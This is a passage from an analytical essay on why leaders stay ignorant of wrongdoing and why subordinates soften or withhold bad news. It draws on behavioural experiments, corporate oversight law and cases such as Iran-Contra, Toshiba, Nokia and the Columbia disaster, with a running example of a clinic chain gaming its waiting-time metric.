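A leader can also distance herself from a harmful act by having someone else do it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some participants decide how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The participants who hired agents never had to tell them to give nothing, because an agent who wanted to be hired again could infer it.

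The clinic chain's chief executive could get the same result by replacing managers who miss the target until she has forty who meet it. She would have selected for gaming without mentioning it to anyone. Using an AI system to schedule patients might distance her from the gaming in a similar way.

A leader can also choose who reports to her. Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, ran an experiment in Lyon with 322 participants, mostly students. Decision makers chose between €9 and €15 for themselves, knowing that one of the options would cancel a €15 donation to a charity for very poor families, but not which one. An adviser, who usually knew, could either tell them and include a picture of someone the charity might help, or send a picture of a cute animal instead.

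In one version, decision makers picked their adviser each round after seeing what each adviser had sent before. About a quarter avoided the advisers who consistently informed them. In another version, a computer assigned the advisers at random. Decision makers who could no longer avoid the information became more generous, but those who wanted it received less because some advisers withheld it. Taking the choice of adviser away from the leader therefore helps only if the advisers are willing to report.

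### From students to chief executives

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, and a chief executive may behave differently. Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues compared students in Norway with a representative sample of the population and found fundamental differences in how selfish the two groups were and which moral motives mattered to them.

The few experiments with real chief executives don't show them to be especially selfish. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) compared 76 chief executives from Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students. One player could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to return. The executives sent and returned more than the students did, although the executives' stakes were ten times higher. *Business Leaders and Strategic Decisions* (SNS, 2020) reports that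 chief executives also cooperated more than a control group in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

Neither experiment gave executives a chance to avoid information, so they don't settle the question. More generous people don't necessarily avoid information less. Ignorance is most useful to someone who would feel obliged to share if they knew the payoffs, whereas a thoroughly selfish person can look at them and take the $6 without discomfort. A decent chief executive might therefore be more tempted to skip the audit than a ruthless one, at least as far as conscience goes.

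There is some evidence from outside the laboratory, though it concerns food choices. Epperson and Gerster, in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of intensively farmed meat at university canteens as well as in the laboratory. People who preferred to avoid the evidence responded particularly strongly when they saw it, which suggests that many had avoided it because they expected it to upset them. The response disappeared within two weeks. If executives are similar, the effect of one alarming memo may not last long.

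The differences in setting may matter more than the differences between people. The dictator can learn the missing fact with one click and has no professional duty to know it. A chief executive's job includes knowing how her clinics are run, but she has to find out through other people, at some expense, and may wait months for an answer. She also has a career to protect, which gives her reasons not to know that the students lacked. The experiments make it quite plausible that ordinary people avoid unwelcome facts even when nobody would penalize them for knowing, but they don't support a claim that 40 percent of chief executives do so.

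### Plausible deniability

A leader has plausible deniability when they can credibly say they were not told. A subordinate can create it by deciding to shield the leader, or the leader can create it by setting a target without saying how to meet it.

A well-known case of shielding is the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran. They used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had restricted such aid. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified to Congress in 1987 that he had approved this use of the money and had deliberately not asked the president, so that he could "provide some future deniability for the President if it ever leaked out." He also said he was convinced that Reagan would have approved.

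If Poindexter's account is true, he chose to keep Reagan ignorant of the diversion. The legal test for willful blindness would then not cover Reagan, because it requires deliberate action by the person who stays ignorant. The congressional committees that investigated said that if the president did not know what his national security advisers were doing, he should have known. That is closer to accusing him of bad management than of willful blindness. Poindexter was confident that he knew what Reagan wanted, but if he had been wrong, shielding Reagan would have taken away the president's only chance to refuse.

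Testimony like Poindexter's is weak evidence of what a leader knew, because a loyal subordinate would say the same thing even if he had told the president. It helps to ask whether the subordinate had anything to gain by taking the blame and whether records from the time support him.

The Japanese electronics company Toshiba shows how senior leaders can create deniability. In 2015 an independent committee reported that the company had overstated its profits by about ¥150 billion over roughly seven years. The committee's report describes "Challenges," demands for higher profit that Toshiba's presidents made to the heads of its businesses, often at monthly meetings. In September 2012, with three days left in the half-year, the president, Norio Sasaki, demanded that the personal computer business improve its profit by ¥12 billion.

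No business can earn that much extra in three days by selling more laptops. A manager who received the demand could either refuse or use accounting to raise the reported profit. Refusing was difficult because, according to the committee, employees could not go against their superiors' wishes. Toshiba's businesses recorded profits early and losses late. A president could have said truthfully that he had asked only for better results, but that would not have excused everything, because the committee also concluded that top executives had known about some of the overstatement.

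Many honest leaders set hard targets and leave the method to their staff, who know the work better. It matters more whether the leader knew of any honest way to meet the target. At the clinic with the notebook, the doctors can see only 60 percent of patients in time. A chief executive who insists on 90 percent without ever having looked at staffing has set a bad target, but if she has seen the staffing figures and still refuses to hire anyone, she has more or less asked her staff to keep the notebook.

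### Laws that change the payoffs

A law that punishes people only if they knew about wrongdoing gives them a reason not to find out. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, made a related argument about companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). An American company can be criminally liable for an employee's crime even if it told the employee not to commit it. If the company investigates its staff, it may deter some crimes, but it also produces evidence that prosecutors can use against it. Beyond some point, harsher penalties may therefore lead the company to investigate less.

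Suppose the clinic chain's chief executive loses 200 if exposed, whether or not she knew, but an audit leaves records that double the chance of exposure to 40 percent. Asking and carrying on is then worth 100 − (0.30 × 0.40 × 200), or 76, the same as when knowledge doubled the penalty. Coffee (2022) describes two groups of critics of corporate criminal liability. The first objects that it conflicts with criminal law's emphasis on intent, and the second, more recent group makes this economic case.

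The obvious remedy is to treat companies better if they look for their own wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) compared liability rules by how well they encourage companies to police themselves. They examined American sentencing guidelines and the legal privileges that protect companies' environmental audit reports in many states. In the worked example, a privilege that kept the audit out of court would bring the chance of exposure back toward 20 percent. Arlen and Kraakman also discuss a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. The example's threshold of 500 is calculated similarly, by dividing the leader's gain of 100 by 20 percent.

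Another answer is to require leaders to look. In 1963 the supreme court of Delaware, the state where many large American companies are incorporated, declined to require boards to set up a "system of espionage" to watch their employees (Langevoort, 2018). In 1996 William Allen, the head of the state's business court, took a different view in the *Caremark* case, and directors now have a duty to ensure that reasonable reporting systems exist. Arlen, in *Potential Directors’ Liability for Inadequate Oversight of Legal/Regulatory Risk*, writes that directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or if they consciously disregard the information it provides.

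These two kinds of liability create opposing incentives. Liability for having no system makes it riskier not to ask. But once a system exists, a director is safer if it reports very little, because only directors who receive a warning can consciously disregard it. Arlen criticizes the original duty on similar grounds in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*. She argues that the duty leaves directors full discretion over compliance, so they can satisfy it with a system that makes profitable crime easier. She wants directors to have more precise duties to obtain information about detected violations and to oversee the investigation.

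Shareholders also find these cases hard to win, because they must show bad faith. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) lists combating willful blindness among the policy reasons for the duty, and describes how courts infer a director's state of mind from evidence such as past warnings. But in a decision described on LexBlog in April 2026, a Delaware court refused to hold directors liable for warning signs they should have recognized, because liability required them to know of evidence of illegality and disregard it. The court dismissed oversight claims against directors of Marriott and SolarWinds after data breaches at both companies, according to The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity and the Duty of Oversight* (2025).

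The duty may not apply to much metric gaming. In *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?*, Arlen argues that the threat of liability is effective only if the harm comes from breaking a law that is "mission critical" for the company. A scheduler who tells patients to call back next month, for example, is probably not breaking any law.

In 2023 the Delaware court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. He argued that officers had no duty comparable to the one in *Caremark*, according to the opinion on Justia. The court held that officers do have such a duty, usually within their own area of responsibility, and that they must report serious warning signs upward. This could matter more for metric gaming than the directors' duty, because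 officers work closer to the people who keep the records.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to sign and personally certify their companies' financial reports. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. The words "to their knowledge" still protect a signer who did not know about a falsehood, but having certified the controls, that signer has less excuse for not knowing.

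Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Under British law since September 2025, a large organization is criminally liable if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits certain kinds of fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that any senior manager knew. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, which gives it a reason to look for fraud. But the organization pays the fine, and the chief executive is penalized only if her board decides to penalize her. In terms of the worked example,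 nobody can say how far her penalty for ignorance has risen above 200.

The British offense would also not cover some gaming. A clinic manager who falsifies waiting times just to collect a bonus is cheating the company rather than benefiting it. If the company used the same false figures to claim payments from a public health service, prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

### Do these duties make leaders ask?

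There isn't much direct evidence. Langevoort reports Arlen's view that *Caremark* did not push boards hard enough to make a difference, and that companies made compliance a higher priority only after federal initiatives had accumulated. That is a historical judgment about compliance in general, and a company can hire a large compliance department and still have a chief executive who never asks where a figure came from. *Conceptualizing Caremark* calls compliance that exists mainly for show "cosmetic compliance" and counts preventing it among the aims of the duty.

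A good test would compare similar leaders with and without a duty to ask, and record what they asked. This comparison is rarely possible, because laws usually apply to every company of a certain kind on the same day. *Caremark* lawsuits are a poor substitute, since they involve companies where something has already gone wrong. The British offense has been in force for little more than a year, which leaves little time to study its effects.

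The laboratory evidence on this question is indirect. Bartling and colleagues show that observers will punish someone for not looking, and the law could make that punishment larger and more certain. Moral appeals look less promising. Grossman and Hua report that labeling a choice as corrupt did not reduce ignorance, and Vu suspects that strong moral emphasis may make people feel threatened and more inclined to look away, though she says this needs more testing.

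Threats can also backfire further down the chain of command. In Fehr and List's experiment, the sender could threaten a small fine if the receiver returned too little money. Receivers returned the most when the sender could have made the threat and chose not to, and the least when the sender made it. If a new duty frightens a chief executive into threatening her clinic managers, they may become less honest with her.

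Changing the default has better evidence behind it, at least in studies of students. The clinic chain's board could have an outside firm phone a sample of patients every month and send the results to every director. The chief executive could still choose not to know, but she would have to cancel the calls in writing and give a reason.

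## Why subordinates soften or withhold bad news

Suppose the clinic chain's chief executive really wants to know about gaming and says so at every meeting. She may still hear nothing about the notebook. The scheduler has told nobody outside the clinic, the clinic manager reports 95 percent, and the regional director, who has begun to have doubts, writes of "some inconsistencies in data entry." Part of the reason is that people pass on bad news less readily than good news, even when they have no boss and nothing to lose.

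### A message for a stranger

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages." In their 1970 experiment, students took a telephone message for another participant who had not yet arrived. The caller wanted him to ring home and mentioned either good or bad news. Students who heard about good news were more likely to pass on the whole message, while those who heard about bad news tended to leave the news out. Rosen and Tesser wanted to exclude other influences, according to the Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. The recipient had never treated the students badly, they had no working relationship with him, and they could expect no obvious reward or punishment for telling him.

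The effect also appears when the messenger never meets the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid returned more of the postcards with good news than of those with bad news.

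Psychologists have suggested that people withhold bad news because they feel guilty about being better off than the hearer, fear a bad reception, or don't want to upset the hearer. Tesser and Rosen tested the guilt explanation in 1972 and found that people were less reluctant to give bad news when they shared the hearer's fate. Fear of a bad reception can't easily explain the postcards, since whoever drops one in a mailbox stays anonymous.

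*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) compared concern for the hearer with fear for oneself as reasons people are reluctant to share bad news. Dibble asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked if they knew the result. The friend needed 75 percent to graduate on time. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of blame did (standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12), and fear of looking bad did not predict it reliably.

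Earlier experiments, mostly based on observed behavior, suggested that messengers wanted to look good. Dibble's findings may differ because of the scenario used. A close friend already knows you well and can hardly blame you for an exam they failed, whereas a regional director might well blame the clinic manager for a figure of 60 percent. Guilt also seems a poor explanation in the clinic chain, because the manager and the director would both lose their bonuses.

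### When the hearer is the boss

In a 1962 study, William Read asked 52 pairs of managers in three large companies, each pair a superior and a direct subordinate, how difficult the subordinate's various problems were. He treated agreement between them as a sign that the subordinate reported problems accurately. Agreement was lower when the subordinate was keen on promotion, especially if he did not trust his superior. This measure is indirect, because two people can discuss a problem openly and still disagree about it. In 1973, Athanassiades similarly treated distortion as a way for subordinates to pursue their own goals. Later evidence on ambition and trust has been inconsistent.

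Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time business students at one university, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (mentioned by 37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). Twenty percent mentioned ethics or fairness.

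A man at a nonprofit said of holes in its research process, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects." Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. This resembles the clinics, where several people may know about the notebook and each may take the others' silence as a sign to keep quiet.

Young business students are not typical employees, though, and keeping quiet just once was enough to be counted. By contrast, the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) found that 65 percent of American employees who had seen misconduct said they reported it. The same person can easily report a theft and keep quiet about problems with a boss's favorite project.

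Some silence involves no decision at all. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists five:

- The boss identifies with the current way of working, so criticizing it means criticizing the boss.
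- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You don't go over the boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These beliefs helped explain some of the silence that other factors did not. They can also make people withhold suggestions that would benefit the organization. Detert and Edmondson found that people often experience reluctance to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than sharp fear, according to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. The scheduler may never have considered phoning the regional director, because schedulers don't do that. A kinder regional director would not change this much, because the scheduler learned that rule elsewhere.

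In *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012) named the way command structures hold back bad news the "hierarchical mum effect". Anyone who delivers bad news risks harming their relationship with the hearer, but a subordinate also depends on the hearer for a living. Bisel and his colleagues expect subordinates to stay silent or use vague or indirect wording, and to do so more when the boss is distant in rank or in day-to-day dealings. The article offers propositions to test but no new data.

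Vague objections can leave a leader with a misleading record. Bisel and Kramer describe an experiment in which people who refused an unethical request generally did not call it unethical. Whether the request came from a supervisor, a coworker or a subordinate made little difference, so politeness probably explains more of this than rank does. If the scheduler tells her manager that the notebook will "get confusing," he can later truthfully say that nobody told him it was wrong.

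### Four motives for silence

Fear, a sense of futility, ambition and loyalty can each keep subordinates silent, but when they are likely to speak up depends on the motive. In the clinic manager's case, each might work as follows.

| Motive | What the manager thinks | When he would tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "They'll fire me or call me a troublemaker." | If nobody could trace the report to him, or if he could afford to lose the job |
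| Futility | "They won't hire another doctor whatever I say." | After seeing the company act on somebody else's report |
| Ambition | "I want the bonus, and then the director's job." | If honesty paid better, or once he had given up on promotion |
| Loyalty | "It would humiliate the director and get my scheduler fired." | In private, to the director, or once silence looked likely to hurt them more |

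An anonymous hotline should help a frightened manager but do very little for one who thinks nobody will act. It may put off a loyal manager, who would see using it as going behind the director's back. An ambitious manager might readily use it to report a nearby clinic.

Subordinates' motives are also often mixed. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees usually gave more than one reason for staying silent, and fear of damaging a relationship, which 27.5 percent mentioned, could reflect either loyalty or self-protection. One man did not want to risk offending a partner in his firm who gave him access to information. He may have felt loyal to the partner, but he also stood to lose that access.

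### Nokia

At the end of 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia made half of all smartphones sold. Over the next three years it failed to produce a phone that could match the iPhone, and in 2013 Microsoft bought its phone businesses. To find out why Nokia failed, Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They asked people at different levels about the same events and, where they could, compared the answers with internal documents from the time.

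Nokia's smartphones ran on Symbian, an old and difficult operating system. Top managers demanded new phones quickly, and software and product managers had to promise delivery dates. One top manager recalled that people always described phones as one or two months away, but the phones came out one or two years late. Because each phone seemed nearly ready, nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. A middle manager described a supervisor telling a subordinate to move the data points on a chart to make it look better to senior executives.

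All four motives appear in the interviews. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. One middle manager wanted to challenge an absurdly optimistic deadline in a meeting, but kept quiet because the thought made his heart race. Others openly discussed whether to tell the top managers that things were going wrong and decided it "won't make things any better." Teams promised early delivery because that won them resources over competing teams. One manager did not want to become known for "constantly criticizing the hard work of others."

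Some subordinates withheld bad news while they waited for others to report theirs first. A software executive explained that his unit did not report an expected delay because it thought another unit would be late first. Once that unit admitted its delay, his could ask for an extra six weeks without taking the blame.

Vuori and Huy think fear was the main reason Nokia's middle managers hid problems. One middle manager told them he knew that concealing problems would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off the dentist. If he had been calmly weighing his career interests, he would have reported the problems early. They also describe a software leader who confronted top managers directly. He had earned millions of euros at Nokia and no longer needed the job, so he had less to fear. The top managers sidelined him, and anyone watching could have concluded that honesty was useless as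 well as dangerous.

Vuori and Huy's evidence for fear has some weaknesses. They conducted the interviews between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost, and a person who helped mislead the company has reason to blame fear of a shouting boss rather than ambition. They later presented their account to 23 of their informants, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers, of whom only 37 replied, and 34 of those confirmed the main findings. These checks show that many insiders found the account convincing, but not how much of the silence would have remained if the bosses had been gentle and the competition for resources just as fierce.

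Nokia's top managers also had some part in choosing what they heard, like the participants in Lyon who avoided informative advisers. One admitted that software staff had tried to say things were going badly and that their concerns had been ignored. Another said he had believed the optimistic reports partly because the alternative was "horrible." A manager who would not promise the impossible lost responsibilities to people who would.

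*Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes further research by Vuori and Huy, who concluded that the board later rebuilt trust by enforcing new norms for its conversations with top managers. The board also had the managers generate many options so that they would be less attached to the existing strategy. Nokia was leaving the phone business during the same period, so it is hard to know how much the new norms contributed.

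### When the bad news is your own score

Some bad news reached Nokia's top managers easily. About a year before the iPhone's launch, a middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens in development. The message went to the chief executive, who agreed and forwarded it with a request for action. People feared the same executives when they withheld other bad news, but that news was about whether they would meet their own deadlines, not about a competitor or a gap in the product range.

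A metric turns much ordinary information into news that reflects on the person reporting it. The messenger in Rosen and Tesser's experiment had nothing to do with the message, but when the clinic manager reports that 60 percent of patients see a doctor in time, he is reporting his own score and giving up his bonus.

The score a manager reports often counts toward the boss's score too. Suppose a regional director's ten clinics report an average of 92 percent. If one clinic's manager reports 60 instead of 95, the average falls to 88.5, below the target, and the director loses a bonus too. So the manager has to give the bad news to someone who stands to lose from it. The director then faces the same choice about telling the chief executive, and may soften the news again.

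The longer the manager waits, the harder it is to report the problem. In the first month he could have reported a bad figure and asked for another doctor. Six months later he has to explain six false figures, all of which the director has already passed on, so the rule against embarrassing the boss gives him a stronger reason to stay silent. The rule about solid data also discourages the scheduler from speaking up, because the official data show 95 percent and her only evidence is a notebook.

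In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks. Employees who felt empowered, as those with good supervisor relationships tended to, were less likely to withhold bad news or gloss over its details. The link was stronger where there was less "bottom-line mentality," meaning a preoccupation with bottom-line results at the expense of other things. This fits the argument about metrics, but a survey like this can't establish which came first, since hiding problems may make an employee feel less empowered.

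### Is fear the main cause?

Some of Detert's research ranks futility above fear as a reason people stay silent at work, although writers on the subject usually begin with fear. In an article published by the University of Virginia's Batten School, he describes four common fears that keep people from speaking up, including fear of economic or career consequences and of social exclusion.

In an article republished by BusinessDay, Detert and his coauthors used answers from 439 full-time employees in the Cornell National Social Survey. According to figures quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), 26 percent said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared personal consequences. At least 54 percent gave neither reason. In a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common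 as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor.

Whether fear ranks above futility as a reason for staying silent depends partly on what counts as fear. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 25 percent mentioned futility and 22.5 percent mentioned retaliation or punishment, which is close to the Cornell result. But 30 percent feared being labeled troublemakers or complainers. Fear probably ranks first if it includes that worry, but slightly below futility if it means only dismissal or a lost promotion.

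The fear of being labeled seems realistic. *Leaders can avoid whistleblower penalty*, from the Center for Positive Organizations, reports experiments in which observers judged non-leaders who spoke out about unethical conduct to be more hostile than people who said nothing. Leaders who spoke out faced a smaller penalty, and in one experiment they benefited.

Fear and futility compound each other, so asking for the main cause may also be slightly the wrong question. Suppose the scheduler would value an end to the notebook at 20, and would lose 50 if she became known as a troublemaker. If she sees a 50 percent chance that reporting it will work and a 10 percent chance of the label, speaking up is worth 10 − 5, or 5. If the chance of success drops to 10 percent, it is worth 2 − 5, or −3, and she keeps quiet. She could truthfully blame either futility, since she would have spoken up if she had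 thought reporting more likely to work, or fear, since speaking up would still be worth 2 without the risk of the label.

Subordinates may soften or withhold bad news because they feel powerless. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison, See and Pan found that people who feel powerless are more likely to stay silent, though less so when their supervisor seems open to hearing from them, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

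But power does not reliably make people candid. Kennedy and Anderson found that the highest-ranking employees had 64 percent lower odds of objecting to unethical practices on principle than the lowest-ranking, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Higher-Ranking People Have More Difficulty Spotting Unethical Behavior*. Experiments that assigned rank at random suggested that rank itself was partly responsible. Fear of superiors alone would not explain this, since the highest-ranking employees have the fewest superiors to fear. They may not see a problem, in which case they are not hiding anything.

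Most of the workplace evidence relies on what people say about their own silence. Rosen and Tesser observed behavior, as did the postcard researchers, but in both studies the messengers were dealing with strangers. Dibble's students reported how they would feel in an imagined situation. Milliken and colleagues asked people to recall their own silence, and suspected that respondents understated it because business students like to see themselves as outspoken. Self-reports are probably least reliable about ambition. A year after the notebook comes to light, the clinic manager will find it easier to say that he was afraid, or that nobody would have listened, than to say that he wanted the bonus.

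The company could learn more about why staff stay silent by changing one thing at a time and counting reports. It might open an anonymous line at a randomly chosen half of its clinics. If reports of gaming rose at those clinics at once, fear had probably been holding staff back. If few people used the line until the company publicly acted on a report, and many did afterward, staff had more likely stayed silent because they thought reporting was pointless.

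## What happens to a warning as it climbs several levels

A scheduler who wants the chief executive to know about gaming usually has to rely on other people to pass the warning on. Suppose the clinic chain has a chief operating officer between the regional directors and the chief executive. Four people must then send the warning upward: the scheduler, the clinic manager, the regional director and the chief operating officer. If each independently does so with probability 0.7, the warning reaches the chief executive with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. In general, if k people must each pass on a warning and each independently does so with probability p, it arrives with probability pᵏ.

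All four people in this chain usually speak up, but the chief executive still misses about three-quarters of the warnings.

### Whispering down the lane

The idea dates from the 1960s. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US State Department, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that errors in a message "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain. He called this "whispering down the lane," according to an Econlib article by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson. In the simple model, though, the surviving share shrinks exponentially. The loss is 30 percent after one person, 51 percent after two, 66 percent after three and 76 percent after four, so each extra level adds less loss than the one before.

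Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a short preview of his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), assumed that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. He therefore expected errors to make things look better more often than worse, whereas random errors would do both about equally. People at the top would get a picture that is "overly optimistic" and reflects their own preconceptions.

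In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson used algebra to try to explain why companies don't keep growing forever. If each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the boss intends, a company with n levels carries out αⁿ⁻¹ of what the top intends. Williamson counted both instructions going down and information coming up. Another Econlib article separates the two losses, using Downs's term "authority leakage" for orders and "information leakage" for reports.

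Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had each person retell a passage or redraw a picture from the previous person's version. After eighteen copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat. The participants had no bonus to protect, and they could be satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details.

Some economists rejected Williamson's conclusion. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring can correct errors, so a company could grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true of copying, but a regional director who receives a garbled report can phone the clinic to check it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also conclude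 that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, but they base this on a computer simulation, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

The simple model's assumption that people decide independently seems more of a problem. People in one region share a climate, so they may all be open or all be afraid. Suppose p is 0.95 in half the regions and 0.45 in the other half, still averaging 0.7. Then 81 percent of warnings from the open regions reach the chief executive, but only 4 percent of those from the fearful regions do. The average is 43 percent, higher than the 24 percent when p is 0.7 everywhere, but she hears almost nothing from the places where she probably has most to learn.

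Several people may also send the same warning. If ten schedulers in a region each report gaming, and each report independently has a 24 percent chance of arriving, at least one gets through 94 percent of the time. But all ten reports go to the same regional director. If the director and the chief operating officer each make a single decision covering all the reports, the chance falls to 49 percent, no matter how many schedulers complain.

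### Omission, shading and summarizing

The model describes omission, in which somebody doesn't pass the warning on. In the 1960s the CIA analyst Sam Adams wrote a memo pointing out that, according to captured documents, the official count of guerrillas in one Vietnamese province was off by a factor of ten. A week later he found the memo upstairs in a folder marked "indefinite hold," as Latham recounts in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*.

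Shading means passing the warning on in weaker words. If each of four people makes a problem sound 20 percent less serious than they believe it is, a warning that starts at 10 on a ten-point scale reaches the chief executive at about 4. She has been warned, but the problem may not seem serious enough to act on.

Summarizing can do similar damage even when nobody wants to hide anything. Suppose forty clinic managers each write one page a month. Four regional directors each condense ten of those pages into one, and the chief operating officer condenses the directors' four pages into one. The chief executive, who could hardly read all forty pages, reads only that one. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites Downs for the point that when many officials condense a message in turn, the result differs greatly in quality from the original.

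The space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented example. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers estimated the damage and presented its results on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report later that year reproduced one of the slides with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in information display.

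According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism" about how deeply foam would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. A quick reader would take this to mean that the estimates erred on the safe side. Smaller type at the bottom described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The piece that hit the wing was therefore about 640 times larger than anything in the tests, but the slide did not state that ratio.

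The manager who had heard the engineers' briefing then summarized it aloud, without the slides, to the next level up, the team in charge of the mission. According to the board, nobody at that meeting asked a technical question. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The board concluded that as information moves up a hierarchy, "key explanations and supporting information is filtered out."

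The engineers had included the crucial number, so this wasn't omission, though it may have been partly shading, since somebody chose that title. A clearer slide might not have changed the decision, because many managers already thought of foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

### What silence should tell a leader

If a chief executive knows that warnings often get lost, she shouldn't find silence very comforting. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent belief that gaming is widespread. If it is, there is a 76 percent chance that she hears nothing. If it isn't, she certainly hears nothing, assuming nobody sends false warnings. After a silent year, Bayes' rule gives the chance of widespread gaming as

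(0.20 × 0.76) ÷ (0.20 × 0.76 + 0.80) = 16 percent.

So silence should barely change her mind. But if she thinks each person passes on 95 percent of warnings, she expects 81 percent to reach her, and the same calculation puts the risk at about 4 percent. Her reasoning is sound and she may be sincere, but she underestimates the risk by a factor of more than three because she overestimates how many warnings reach her.

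This mistake is easy to make because she remembers the warnings that reached her and has no record of the others. Even if she correctly estimates 0.7 for each person, she arrives at 7 percent if she forgets to multiply across all four.

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) contains a well-known argument that silence shouldn't protect anyone. His example is a seller who may withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. Suppose each regional director has an audit result that he may show to the chief executive or keep to himself, but can't alter. The result gives the true share of patients seen in time, which is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent.

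1. If silence told her nothing, she would assume the average, 75 percent.
2. Directors with 80 or 90 would then show their results, because they look better than 75.
3. She would realize that a silent director must have 60 or 70, and assume 65.
4. The director with 70 would now show his result too.
5. Only directors with 60 would stay silent, and she would know exactly what their silence meant.

Economists call this unraveling. It depends on her being sure that the silent director has a result. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that only half the directors have had an audit, and a director without one can't prove it. A silent director may now have no result, in which case the region's expected score is 75, or may be hiding a 60 or a 70. Weighing these possibilities by their probabilities, she estimates a silent director's region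 at about 72. Directors with a 60 or a 70 are therefore better off keeping quiet, and the unraveling stops. She now overrates a region with a hidden 60 by about 12 points.

In this example, her estimate of silent regions is right on average, but she can't tell which directors are hiding something. A regional director can therefore gain from seeming poorly informed, for much the same reason that a chief executive can.

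Metric gaming also breaks Milgrom's assumption that information can't be falsified, because the clinic manager can change the waiting times. Even when the theory's assumptions hold, people may not reason as it predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and on average these beliefs were accurate. This suggests that withholding bad news was often sensible because receivers were trusting.

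### Paying people to agree

So far p has been a fixed number, but a leader's own way of judging people can change it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a boss who wants the truth can end up paying for agreement. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. A boss wants to know some quantity and asks an employee to investigate. The harder the employee works, the more accurate his estimate.
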